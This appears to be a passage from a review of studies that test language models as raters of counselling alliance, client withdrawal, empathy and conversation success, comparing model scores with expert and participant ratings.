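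Even the therapeutic alliance's well-established link with treatment outcomes is modest. In a meta-analysis of 295 studies, Fluckiger (2018) reported a correlation of 0.278 for face-to-face therapy and 0.275 for internet therapy, which means the alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Since the alliance predicts so little of the outcome, there is little reason to expect a single behavioural cue to indicate the strength of the alliance with much precision.

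### The missing research on lateness

Dropping out is a much more drastic step than arriving ten minutes late, and the studies above don't show that the two have the same cause. In the review by Holdsworth and colleagues, punctuality appears only in one rating scale, which was designed for forensic settings and combines punctuality with attendance. None of these meta-analyses reports an effect size for the link between client lateness and the alliance.

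Psychologists have studied lateness much more thoroughly at work. One theory is that unhappy employees withdraw gradually, first coming late, then missing work, then quitting. *Correlates of employee lateness* (Koslowsky, Sagie and colleagues, 1997) found support for this in 30 samples. Lateness correlated at 0.40 with absence and 0.27 with quitting.

Later evidence supported the theory less strongly. In *A meta‐analysis of the interrelationships between employee lateness, absenteeism, and turnover*, Berry, Lelchook and Clark (2012) found that lateness had a correlation of 0.26 with absence and only 0.01 with quitting. The correlations were even smaller in the most recent studies. They concluded that lateness, absence and quitting don't form a single kind of withdrawal, though the step-by-step theory still fitted their data better than competing theories did.

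The result could be stronger or weaker for clients than for employees. An employee who is late risks losing pay or the job. A late client mainly loses part of their own session, and a volunteer in a research study may lose little that they value. A client's lateness might therefore reflect their feelings more than an employee's does. But people can also be careless about appointments they can miss without consequences, whatever they think of the counsellor.

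### Innocent explanations

In *A new perspective on employee lateness*, Koslowsky proposed that lateness has two separate sources. One is a person's attitude to the job, and the other includes personality, the journey to work, culture and conflicts between work and family. Counselling clients have similar reasons to be late, such as coming off a night shift, putting a child to bed or waiting for a bus. Online clients don't have to travel, but they still have to find a private room.

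Illness also makes silence harder to interpret. If hopelessness and anxiety reduce participation, a client may be quiet because of the problem that brought them to counselling. This is less likely to explain the two CARE sessions, because Li and colleagues screened out volunteers with severe symptoms, but it could matter a great deal in a clinic.

Short answers can also be a habit. Some people write short messages to everyone, especially on a phone. One study that Weller describes found that resistance varied mainly between clients and from moment to moment within sessions, with little sign that the therapist's interventions influenced it. Some of what looks like a reaction to the counsellor may therefore be how the client usually behaves.

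Norms of punctuality also differ between cultures. Around 1980, Robert Levine and colleagues asked students in Brazil and California how many minutes after the agreed time a friend would count as late for lunch. The average answer was about 34 minutes in Brazil and about 19 in California. A counsellor who takes offence when a client is ten minutes late may be applying a standard that the client has never held.

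Culture explains less about long silences. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found that each language's average gap was within a quarter of a second of the overall average. They studied speech, and norms for text may vary more, but cultural differences probably don't explain why a client disappears for ten minutes in the middle of a conversation.

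These explanations make a cue less informative, but not worthless. A cue is evidence of a weak alliance if it is more common when the alliance is weak than when it is strong. But nobody has measured how much more common lateness is when the alliance is weak.

### One late arrival and a pattern of them

A careful rater should change a score very little because of one late arrival, and even less because of the client's apology, which would probably have come whether the bond was strong or weak. In the sleeping client's session, the rater would then base the bond score almost entirely on the rest of the conversation. The unanswered question at the end is a second warning sign, but it isn't fully independent of the lateness, because a client who was exhausted at the start may have fallen asleep again.

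How strongly repeated lateness points to a weak alliance depends on what else could cause it. In a made-up example, one client in five has a weak alliance and is late for 20% of sessions, while the others are late for 10%. Each client's chance of being late is the same at every session, whether or not they were late before. The middle column of the table shows how likely it is that the alliance is weak, given the client's record. The last column also assumes that one client in 20, whatever their alliance, has a standing problem, such as shift work, that makes them late for 80% of their sessions.

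| Client's record | Chance of a weak alliance | Chance if some clients have a standing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 20% | 20% |
| Late for the one session observed | 33% | 30% |
| Late for four of five sessions | 78% | 24% |

When some clients have standing problems, such as an awkward timetable, four late arrivals out of five hardly change the estimated probability of a weak alliance, because a client who is late that often is much more likely to have an awkward timetable than a poor relationship. If no clients had such problems, the same record would make a weak alliance likely. The probability would also be higher if a weak alliance made some clients late nearly every week. In general, though, constant lateness suggests a constant cause, and the rater has to find out whether that cause is the counsellor.

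Asking the client is the obvious way to find out. If the answer rules out an ongoing problem, the estimate in this example returns to 78%. But the question needs some tact. In Fisher's *The Case of the Late Client*, a therapist raises a client's lateness before the two have built enough trust, and the client feels confronted. The client is 15 minutes late to the next session, which the therapist counts as an improvement.

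A rater who can't ask the client for an explanation should look for changes in the client's behaviour. If a client was punctual for two months and then starts arriving late, answering more briefly and leaving questions unanswered, personality and culture don't explain the change well, though a new job or an illness might. A weakening alliance becomes more likely if the change follows a disagreement with the counsellor, or if the client also puts less effort into the work during sessions. To see these changes, a rater needs several sessions from the same client, with the times of the messages.

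## Comparisons with expert raters

Lateness is weak evidence about a relationship, but psychologists have described in some detail other behaviors that suggest a client is withdrawing. Experts who look for these behaviors are a useful check on a model rater, as long as both work from the same transcript.

### The signs of a rupture

Catherine Eubanks, Christopher Muran and Jeremy Safran wrote the manual for the Rupture Resolution Rating System in 2015 and revised it in 2022. Observers use it to recognise ruptures, which are strains or breakdowns in the working alliance, and a therapist's attempts to repair them. Seven of the system's 14 rupture markers are forms of withdrawal, in which the client moves away from the therapist or the work of therapy.

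| Withdrawal marker | What the client does |
|---|---|
| Minimal response | Goes silent or gives short answers that shut down the therapist's attempts at discussion |
| Deferential and appeasing | Complies too readily, which avoids conflict and hides what the client really thinks |
| Avoidant storytelling or topic shift | Tells stories or changes the subject to avoid the work |
| Abstract communication | Uses vague language that keeps the therapist away from the client's real concerns |
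| Denial | Denies an obvious feeling, or the importance of something that plainly matters, and so closes the topic |
| Content/affect split | Shows an emotion that doesn't fit the story |
| Self-criticism and hopelessness | Sinks into self-blame or despair that shuts the therapist out |

The other seven are forms of confrontation, in which the client moves against the therapist. Clients may complain about the therapist, the activities, the lack of progress or the practical arrangements. They may also reject what the therapist suggests, defend themselves against perceived criticism, or try to control the therapist.

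Lateness is not among the 14 markers. Most of the withdrawal markers depend on how a behaviour affects the conversation. An "I guess so" counts as a minimal response only if it helps to close off the discussion, so an observer has to read what comes before and after it. Silence can also count as a minimal response, and the unanswered "Are you still online?" in the sleeping client's session might qualify. Deferential agreement is harder to spot, because a client who hides their disagreement well, as Rennie's client Jack did, leaves no sign of it.

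### Twenty-one scripted chats

Models can recognise these markers when they have a list of them. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) adapted examples from the manual into 21 chats of about five turns between a client and a counselling chatbot. Fourteen chats contained one rupture and seven combined two. A clinician on the team checked the chats. To make the task easier, the researchers grouped the 14 markers as subtypes under six categories.

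Twenty-two mental health experts took part, ranging from doctoral students in clinical programmes to experienced psychologists and social workers. In an hour-long video call, each expert read seven of the 21 chats, chose a category and subtype for each chat, and explained the choice. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking labelled all 21.

All three models chose the intended category every time. Gemini also got every subtype right, Claude missed one (95.2%) and ChatGPT missed two (90.5%). The experts chose the intended category in 73.4% of their 154 answers and the intended subtype in 55.8%.

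The results don't show that the models understand ruptures better than clinicians do. The models' prompt contained the manual's definitions of all 14 markers, and the scripts came from the same manual, so a model could succeed by matching one text to the other. The description of the experts' task mentions a briefing and menus of categories but no such definitions. Knowing the manual seems to help with the task. Experts who already knew the rating system fairly well chose the intended category 80.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the others, while years of clinical experience made no clear difference.

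The intended answers are also open to dispute. In script 12 the client was supposed to be defensive, which is a form of confrontation, but all seven experts who read it chose minimal response. In script 10 the client was supposed to be telling stories to avoid the work, but six experts thought the client was rejecting the chatbot's suggestion. The models chose the intended category in both scripts, so they disagreed with nearly every expert. When seven trained readers independently give the same answer, the answer key may be wrong. Leaving out these two scripts would raise the experts' agreement to about 80% for categories and 61% for subtypes, so the disputed scripts explain only part of the gap.

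A more serious limitation is that every script contained a rupture, so the study can't show how often the models would report one where there was none. One expert said of script 8, which was written to show minimal responses, that short answers might be normal for this client, in which case "it wouldn't be a type of rupture." A model that labeled every short answer as withdrawal would do well on these scripts but badly in ordinary sessions, where many short answers are harmless.

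### Single phrases and whole conversations

The models and the experts also gave different kinds of reasons. The models usually quoted a phrase and matched it to a category. For script 2, ChatGPT wrote that the user "explicitly and firmly dismisses" the chatbot's suggestion to break assignments into smaller steps. When Claude found two ruptures in one script, it supported both with phrases but didn't explain how they developed over the conversation.

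The experts combined evidence from several turns. In script 18, a client described a fight with her sister as funny and added smiley emojis. One expert concluded from the topic, the laughter and the emojis that the client wasn't facing what she felt. Another wondered whether "funny" was sarcastic, and said they couldn't tell from the text alone. Several hesitated between categories, or said they would normally rely on tone of voice and body language.

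Lee and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on explicit wording and experts on context. This would fit CARE's diagnosis, but the comparison isn't fair. The prompt told the models to explain each rupture in one sentence and add no other comments, which left them no room to express doubt or trace a pattern across turns, while the experts had an hour to talk. The models' stated reasons also may not show how they reached their answers. A better test would use scripts in which no single phrase reveals the rupture, such as one where a client's replies gradually shrink from a paragraph to a word.

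### Repairing a rupture

The models were better at naming ruptures than at responding to them. Lee and colleagues had each model choose one of the manual's ten repair strategies for each script and write the chatbot's next message. The experts rated these messages 2.99 on average, on a scale from 1 ("not at all effective") to 5 ("most effective"). Claude averaged 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88, and the overall test for differences between the models narrowly missed significance.

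Many experts found the messages a reasonable first step, and one called them "Better than expected for AI". Their most common complaint was that the models moved to solutions too quickly. Gemini chose to change the tasks or goals in 11 of the 21 scripts. Experts usually said they would first acknowledge the client's feelings and then ask open questions. Some objected that the models assumed what a client felt without asking.

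The rating of 2.99 is hard to interpret because the experts didn't rate any messages written by people. They also knew they were judging a chatbot, and eight of the 22 had a negative view of AI in counselling. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that can label a problem will also act on it sensibly. For a model rater, acting on a rupture would mean lowering the alliance score by a suitable amount, but Lee and colleagues didn't ask for alliance scores.

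This leaves two explanations for why CARE gave high scores to clients who may have been withdrawing. CARE is much smaller and older than the three models in this study, and might have failed the labelling task too. Or its scores may have been high because it had to answer a questionnaire as the client, and none of the items was about withdrawal. A model might recognise a minimal response when that is one of the labels listed, but miss it when rating how well two people get on.

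### Specific and general questions

A study of Japanese counselling offers some support for the second explanation. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, compared four models available in mid-2026 with 15 counselling experts. The study used 18 simulated sessions in which AI models played both counsellor and client. The counsellors were GPT-4-turbo with a minimal instruction, the same model with a structured prompt that required two reflections before every question, and Claude 3 Opus with the structured prompt.

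Eight to ten experts rated each session from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on four qualities from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. One of these qualities, partnership, is how far the counsellor collaborates with the client. Each model scored every session three times on each quality.

All four models rated overall quality much higher than the experts did, by 1.17 points (Claude Opus 4.8) to 1.93 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash). They did not rate everything higher, though. Claude Opus 4.8 rated partnership just 0.02 points lower than the experts did. The table shows the average scores for the two GPT-4-turbo counsellors.

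| Rater | Partnership: minimal instruction | Partnership: structured prompt | Overall: minimal instruction | Overall: structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.09 | 3.20 | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.61 | 4.00 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.50 | 4.42 | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.00 | 3.19 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Fable 5 | 1.94 | 3.83 | 4.44 | 3.97 |

On partnership, every model agreed with the experts that the counsellor with the minimal instruction was clearly worse. Gemini was even harsher than the experts, yet it gave the same sessions 4.72 out of 5 for overall quality. By the same measure, Claude Opus 4.8 rated the two counsellors almost equally, and GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 preferred the one the experts thought worse. A uniform positivity bias would not explain this reversal, because it would not change the order of the counsellors.

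The models could evidently detect the poor collaboration, but it had little effect on their overall verdicts. Their written reasons suggest that they often rewarded a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts criticised shallow responses to emotion and too much direction. CARE similarly appeared to rely on "sorry" and "thanks", although these models are much stronger than CARE.

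There are other possible explanations. The experts rated all the qualities of a session, so their low scores for partnership may have pulled down their overall scores. The models scored each quality in a separate request, with nothing to keep their answers consistent. Each counsellor had only six sessions. The raters were judging the counsellor, so the study doesn't show how models treat a client who withdraws.

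Specific questions didn't always help either. When rating how well the counsellor handled the client's arguments against changing, the models gave scores 0.93 to 1.50 points higher than the experts did. The simulated clients were so compliant that they rarely made such arguments. With little to judge, the models gave high scores, while the experts stayed near the middle of the scale and barely agreed with one another.

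### Consistent scores and divided experts

In the Japanese study, scores that were consistent between runs could still be far from the experts'. Gemini gave all six sessions by the third counsellor, Claude 3 Opus, the top score for overall quality in all three runs, while the experts gave them an average of 3.25. Across models and qualities, the intraclass correlation between runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.96.

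The experts agreed poorly with one another. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 for overall quality and three of the four other qualities, and 0.03 for the handling of arguments against change. The experts had received no joint training in how to use the scales. Kiuchi and colleagues therefore compared the models with the experts' average ratings, which are much more stable. A model checked against only one expert could have looked wrong because that expert had unusual views.

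### Counsellors who say little

Model raters can also be too harsh on people who say little. Counsellors often respond with "uh-huh", "I see" or a few sympathetic words to keep the client talking. Qi (2026), in *When Less Is More*, collected 883 points in Chinese, Japanese and English conversations where a human counsellor had done this. Two small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, rated the real replies and replies written by other models.

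The quality score was the average of ratings for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety, with a maximum of 2.25. The counsellors' replies scored 0.46 in Chinese, 0.52 in Japanese and 0.68 in English. Without instructions to be brief, GPT-5.4 wrote much longer replies, which scored 2.23 in Chinese and 2.12 in Japanese. When Qi told it to be brief, its score in Chinese fell to 0.41.

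The rubric partly explains the counsellors' low scores, because it rewards comprehensiveness and a two-word reply can't be comprehensive. But leaving out that criterion hardly changes the result. In Chinese, the counsellors' replies would still earn only 1.73 of the remaining 7 points, compared with 6.93 for GPT-5.4. The raters even scored the counsellors' real words as less authentic, at 0.59 out of 3 compared with 2.97 for GPT-5.4.

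The same raters judged the replies very differently when asked how likely each one was to interrupt the client. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave the counsellors' Chinese replies 0.12 and GPT-5.4's long ones 3.62. As in the Japanese study, the models could identify the problem when asked about it directly, but their judgements of quality didn't reflect it.

The reference here is what counsellors did, which is a weaker standard than an expert rating. Qi chose moments where a counsellor had been brief and brevity seemed appropriate, but no experts compared the short replies with the long ones. In some cases a longer reply might have been just as good.

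Judging mainly by the words on the page could explain both this result and CARE's apparently conflicting error, a high score for a client whose printed replies were short. A rater who judges this way would find little to credit in a counsellor's short reply and little evidence of a poor relationship in a client's. This is only a conjecture, since Qi's models rated single replies by counsellors and CARE rated whole sessions from the client's point of view.

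### Judging empathy

Models can come close to experts when the evidence is in the words and the question is specific about what to look for. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one party described a problem and the other offered support. Three experts and three models answered 21 questions from four rating schemes. For example, they rated how far the supporter encouraged the other party to say more.

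The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median kappa across the questions was 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, and 0.58 between pairs of experts. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the researchers compared its ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is less erratic than any one expert's, but compared the experts with each other individually.

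Agreement between the model and the experts depended heavily on the question. It was 0.86 for encouraging the other person to elaborate. Questions and invitations to continue are easy to find in a text. Agreement was only 0.17 for dismissing the person's emotions, although pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. A reply can dismiss someone's feelings in friendly words. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everyone has. The 0.17 figure comes from one rating scheme with only 50 conversations, so it is weak evidence that models struggle with this kind of reply.

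Untrained people, like language models, can be misled by kind-sounding words. One of the paid online workers who rated the same conversation thought that this sentence validated the person's emotions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one worker saw validation or understanding. The workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and they agreed with the experts less than the models did.

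### When the experts heard more than the model

Comparisons with experts are harder to interpret when the experts had more than the transcript. *SocialLM* (Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings with those of trained coders on 20 social signals, such as a patient's warmth or attentiveness, in 508 three-minute slices of visits to American doctors. The coding system covers non-verbal behaviour as well as speech, according to *Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2024), which used the same coded visits.

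The coders almost certainly listened to the recordings. The original project made audio recordings of the visits, and annotators in a related study, *ConverSense* (Bedmutha, Tsedenbal and colleagues, 2024), coded slices of recordings from the same collection. In *An Evaluation of Patient-Physician Communication Style During Telemedicine Consultations*, which used the same type of rating, coders based their scores on each speaker's emotional tone. The language models received only words, transcribed automatically.

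With these inputs, the models did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers turned each rating into a choice between two levels and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the two. Guessing gives 0.5. The best combination of model and prompt, Llama 3.1 405B with worked examples, averaged 0.588. All three models are now old, and newer ones might do better, but their input would still lack the speakers' tone of voice. Some of the hardest slices were physical examinations, in which the doctor said little beyond brief instructions.

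In the slices that the models judged most accurately, about 3.5% of the words were polite ones such as "please" and "thanks", compared with 0.6% in the slices they judged least accurately. The accurate slices also had about twice as many positive words. The researchers suggest that the models rely partly on emotional language, which fits the diagnosis of CARE. But this analysis measures how often the models were right, so it doesn't show whether they gave overly favourable ratings when a polite patient was disengaged. Politeness is also part of this coding system's definition of respect, so polite words are legitimate evidence for that signal.

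The prompted models also seem to have missed useful information in the transcripts they received. The researchers trained BERT, a much smaller and older language model, on the coders' ratings. From transcripts alone, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.705 for how involved patients were in the interaction, while the prompted models scored between 0.442 and 0.544. However, BERT may have learned a shortcut. The coders rated patients as highly involved in 30% of slices from the middle of a visit but only about 10% of those from the beginning or end, so recognising a greeting or a goodbye would have helped BERT predict the ratings.

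## Comparisons with the participants' own ratings

Participants draw on private experience, so their ratings are a more demanding check on a model rater than an expert's. The check is imperfect because people can be polite in questionnaires too. A client who thanks a counsellor they dislike may also rate them generously, and a model that took the thanks as sincere would then look accurate.

### Older adults and a talking robot

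In March 2023, a group of Swedish adults aged 66 to 86 each talked for about seven minutes with Furhat, a robot whose replies came from GPT-3.5. *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (Irfan, Miniota and colleagues, 2024) used 25 of these conversations to test a scale for judging enjoyment from video. Participants had rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the conversation was satisfying, fun, interesting and strange. Three experts then watched the videos and rated each person's enjoyment. On the experts' scale, the middle score of 3 stands for "Politely keeping up the interaction", while a 5 requires immersion or a deeper connection with the robot.

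In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the transcripts of these conversations, machine-translated into English. The oldest model was GPT-3.5 and the newest were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model played the robot and rated statements such as "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me". The table compares the models' scores with the participants' ratings. Comfort is the strangeness item reverse-scored, so a high score means the conversation did not feel strange.

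| Rating | Correlation, across the five models | Participants' average | Models' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.46 to 0.72 | 4.00 | 3.32 to 4.00 |
| Satisfaction | 0.18 to 0.65 | 3.29 | 3.56 to 4.06 |
| Interest | 0.34 to 0.67 | 3.20 | 3.38 to 4.36 |
| Comfort | −0.44 to −0.67 | 3.00 | 3.60 to 4.14 |

The models ordered the participants by enjoyment better than the experts did. The experts' overall scores correlated at only 0.26 with the participants' ratings of fun, although the experts had video and the models had only a translated transcript. But 25 people are too few for precise comparisons. A correlation of 0.72 in a sample this size is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.87.

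The averages don't fit a uniform positivity bias. All five models overestimated satisfaction, interest and comfort, but none overestimated enjoyment, and the two Claude models underestimated it by about 0.7 points.

Video didn't always help the experts interpret a participant's behaviour. When one participant sat in silence, waiting for the robot to continue, the experts gave that turn a 1, a 2 and a 3, because they interpreted the silence differently, as discomfort, boredom or politeness. Another participant laughed off the robot's many failures and kept the conversation going. The experts scored this participant's enjoyment well above the participant's own low ratings. CARE made a similar error with the sleeping client, but the experts were human and had seen the participant's face.

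### What a list of positive words can do

VADER, a much simpler program, did about as well as the language models on enjoyment. It measures how positive a text is by looking up its words in a dictionary of positive and negative terms and applying a few rules. In a preliminary analysis by Lockwood and colleagues, its scores correlated at 0.67 with the participants' enjoyment and 0.56 with their satisfaction. Its correlation with interest was 0.33, too weak to rule out chance, while the language models' correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.67.

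Counting positive words, without following the conversation, is therefore enough to guess fairly well who enjoyed it, at least when healthy volunteers chat with a robot. This is consistent with the language models also relying on positive words, but it doesn't show that they did. Two sets of scores that each correlate at 0.67 with the participants' own ratings can have almost any correlation with each other, from −0.10 to 1. A correlation near 1 between the word counts and the language models' ratings would suggest that the models were measuring little more than positive wording, but Lockwood and colleagues don't report that correlation.

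VADER's success also suggests that positive words were good evidence of enjoyment in these conversations, so a rater wouldn't be wrong to give them weight. The worry about CARE is about clients whose words and conduct conflict, and a correlation across all participants provides little evidence about those cases.

### The negative correlation with comfort

The models seem to have done much worse on comfort. Taken at face value, the results show that they gave the highest scores to the people who felt least comfortable. Lockwood and colleagues attribute this to the models confusing comfort with engagement. Someone who finds a robot strange may ask it many curious questions, which a model could mistake for ease.

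A scoring error could more simply explain the negative correlations with comfort. The comfort score comes from a single statement, "It felt strange talking to the robot", whose answers have to be reversed so that 5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2 and so on. If the researchers reversed the models' answers but not the participants', or reversed the participants' answers twice, every correlation would keep its size and change its sign. The models' true correlations with comfort would then be 0.44 to 0.67, about as high as those for enjoyment.

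The published averages don't show whether the participants' scores run from strange to comfortable or the other way, because the participants' average was 3.00, the middle of the scale, and reversing the scores would leave it unchanged. The public record of the data, *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES) Dataset* (2024), lists the statement as participants read it but doesn't indicate the direction of the stored scores either.

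The correlations are more informative. After reversing the strangeness item, Irfan and colleagues found that the four ratings tended to vary together. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.84, and it fell when they removed any one item. People who enjoyed the conversation therefore tended to be comfortable, so if a model's scores rise with enjoyment, they should usually rise with comfort too.

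How far a model can depart from this pattern has a mathematical limit. The model that correlated at 0.72 with enjoyment had a correlation of −0.44 or lower with comfort. The correlation between the participants' own enjoyment and comfort can then be no higher than

0.72 × (−0.44) + √((1 − 0.72²) × (1 − 0.44²)) ≈ 0.31

The same calculation gives at most 0.40 for satisfaction and comfort, and 0.37 for interest and comfort. If comfort were this weakly related to the other three ratings, those three would have to be very closely related to each other for alpha to reach 0.84, and removing comfort would raise alpha above 0.9. But Irfan and colleagues found that removing comfort lowered alpha. So if both teams analysed the same participants, they must have coded comfort in opposite directions.

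The arithmetic doesn't show which team made the mistake. The later analysis is more likely to contain it, because people would more naturally enjoy conversations in which they feel comfortable. The experts' enjoyment scores also rose with the participants' comfort as Irfan and colleagues coded it, with a correlation of 0.42.

A further test by Lockwood and colleagues fits this explanation. They had GPT-4o write 96 conversations, ranging from happy to hostile, and the five models rated them. Ratings on the strangeness item had a rank correlation of −1.0 with how positive the conversation was. A sensible rater would find a hostile conversation stranger than a happy one, and would produce this result if nobody had reversed the answers. Lockwood and colleagues instead treat it as a repeat of the comfort failure.

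However, the models' scores correlated weakly and negatively with the experts' overall ratings (−0.21 to −0.33). A positive correlation would be more likely if both the models and the experts were following the participants' comfort. With 25 conversations, though, correlations this weak could be due to chance.

A coding mistake would not explain why the models overestimated comfort by about 0.9 points on average, because the participants' average is 3.00 whichever way the scale is coded.

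### A withdrawal put into words

In a small live study, Lockwood and colleagues avoided the coding problem by comparing strangeness ratings directly. Four members of their laboratory talked with Nao, a small humanoid robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. After each turn, the participant and the model rated the conversation without seeing each other's scores.

Two participants asked the robot about consciousness and souls. Both gave strangeness a final rating of 5, while the model gave it a 1. One participant's rating had risen from 2 to 5 over four turns, but the model's score for each turn stayed at 2. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that the model mistook philosophical curiosity for comfort. The participants' words may also have contained no evidence of strangeness, because people don't necessarily mention that a conversation feels strange. The model also received photographs of their faces,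 but we don't know whether these showed any unease.

The fourth participant asked for audio only. They told the robot about a bad day and then played a version of Twenty Questions with it. At the eighth turn they refused to ask another question and said "I don't want to talk to you." The model lowered its enjoyment score from 4 to 2 and raised strangeness from 1 to 3.

Lockwood and colleagues present this as evidence that the model can detect disengagement from behaviour, but a model that relied entirely on verbal content would have lowered its score too, because the participant had announced the disengagement. Whether the score should have fallen earlier depends on which of the paper's two accounts is right. In one, engagement was stable for seven turns, so there was nothing to detect earlier. In the other, the participant disengaged gradually over the eight turns, and the model detected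 this only at the end.

### Emotion labels and synthetic faces

Lockwood and colleagues also tried to restore some of what the Swedish transcripts had lost. For one test, GPT-4o-mini labelled the emotion in each turn, including how positive and intense it was. For another, an image generator produced faces to match these labels, all based on the same neutral female face.

When given the labels, GPT-4o scored all the participants' items lower, by 0.69 standard deviations for interest, 0.50 for enjoyment and 0.46 for comfort. This moved its comfort scores closer to the participants' average but its enjoyment scores further from it. Claude Sonnet's scores hardly changed. Only Claude received the faces, which made no clear difference to its scores on these items, although it rated the humans as happier and more lifelike on other questionnaires. Neither the labels nor the faces fixed the comfort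 correlations.

This is a weak test of whether non-verbal evidence would help. The researchers had no videos, so a second model inferred the labels from the words, and the faces illustrated those labels. A participant who said "how interesting" while looking uncomfortable would probably have received a positive label and a pleasant face, whereas real photographs might have shown some of the discomfort. If the comfort correlations were negative because of a coding mistake, extra evidence could not have corrected them.

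### Conversations between strangers

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, on conversations between two people instead of a person and a robot. The conversations came from CANDOR, a public collection of video calls between American strangers who had been told to talk for at least 25 minutes. Four models scored 1,636 of these calls from 0 to 10 for success.

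Withanage, Redcay and Espy-Wilson (2026) devised the reference score in *Acoustic and Facial Markers of Perceived Conversational Success in Spontaneous Speech*. It averages 11 survey items, including how each person felt at the beginning, middle and end of the call, how much they enjoyed it, and how much they liked the other person. Because both speakers share a single score, it can hide disengagement. If one person had a lovely time and the other was bored, the call can come out as average.

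The table shows the rank correlation between each model's scores and this reference, using whichever prompt worked best.

| Model | From the transcript | From the audio |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | not tested |

Even the best correlation is modest, and choosing the best prompt after seeing the results slightly inflates all of them. Audio helped one model and hurt two. A recording restores tone of voice and pauses, so audio should have helped more consistently if missing evidence were the main problem. But these fairly small open models may be poor at using half an hour of sound, so their mixed results don't show that the recordings lacked useful evidence.

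Züfle and colleagues also tested a very simple rule, which was to assume that the longer of two transcripts came from the better conversation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For pairs made up of one of the 91 most successful calls and one of the 35 least successful, the rule was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 94.3% using the best model's scores. For more ordinary pairs, in which the participants' scores differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule was right 61.3% of the time and the best model 66.4%.

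Length works here partly because it reflects conduct, namely how long people chose to stay, and a transcript preserves that at least roughly. The participants had to talk for 25 minutes but could carry on if they were enjoying themselves, so a longer call suggests that they liked each other. But the rule depends on the setting. A long call to an airline usually means that something has gone wrong. Züfle and colleagues also collected 200 calls in which people booked or changed a flight, and in 65.0% of pairs, the shorter call was the one in which human judges thought the agent had done the task better.

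The study doesn't show whether the models based their scores on length, positive words or something subtler. Züfle and colleagues report how well the models' scores matched the participants' ratings, but not how closely the scores followed length. They also propose a way to put different models' scores on a common scale. This leaves the order of the conversations unchanged, so it can't correct a model that misjudges disengaged speakers.

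### Predicting success without any words

Conduct alone predicts these ratings about as well as the best of the four models does. In *Multi Modal Perceived Conversation Success Prediction*, Withanage, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on 500 CANDOR calls without using any of the words spoken. Its inputs were the length of the call, the timing of turns, pitch and loudness, estimates of how the speakers' mouths and tongues moved, and how closely their facial expressions followed each other. On calls not used in training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the participants' scores.

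Length and timing provided most of the information. Either one alone predicted the scores better than always guessing the average. None of pitch, loudness, facial expression or mouth movements did so alone. Even with all of these included, the average error was only 4.7% lower than for guessing the average.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the language models, because only the wordless model learned from the participants' ratings. The reference score also favours conduct a little, because Withanage and colleagues found two groups of related survey items and kept the group that better separated calls by how far the speakers' behaviour converged. Still, the result shows that there is useful evidence outside the words. Two raters with correlations of about 0.3 could be using quite different evidence, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

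Some of these cues mean different things in different settings. In the video calls, the most successful conversations had more turns and shorter pauses than the least successful ones. In the five-minute, face-to-face conversations that Withanage and colleagues also studied, pairs of two autistic or two non-autistic people had fewer and longer turns when the conversation went well. In both settings, successful conversations had less silence between turns. A model that learned from the calls to rate frequent turns highly would misjudge these pairs.

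### Engagement in therapy and the problem of attendance

In therapy, models' scores have correlated moderately with patients' own reports when the models were asked specific questions. On the engagement scale by Eberhardt and colleagues, which is mostly about homework, Llama 3.1 8B's average score for each of the 155 patients correlated with the patient's motivation (0.413), the patient's rating of the alliance (0.376), and the therapist's rating of the alliance (0.406). The motivation questionnaire includes a statement about finding therapy boring, so the transcripts may contain some signs of boredom.

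The score also correlated at −0.304 with symptoms at session 25, so patients who seemed more engaged tended to have fewer symptoms later. This doesn't show that engagement helped them, because the correlation isn't adjusted for how ill they were at the start. Patients with milder symptoms may find it easier to do their homework and talk about it.

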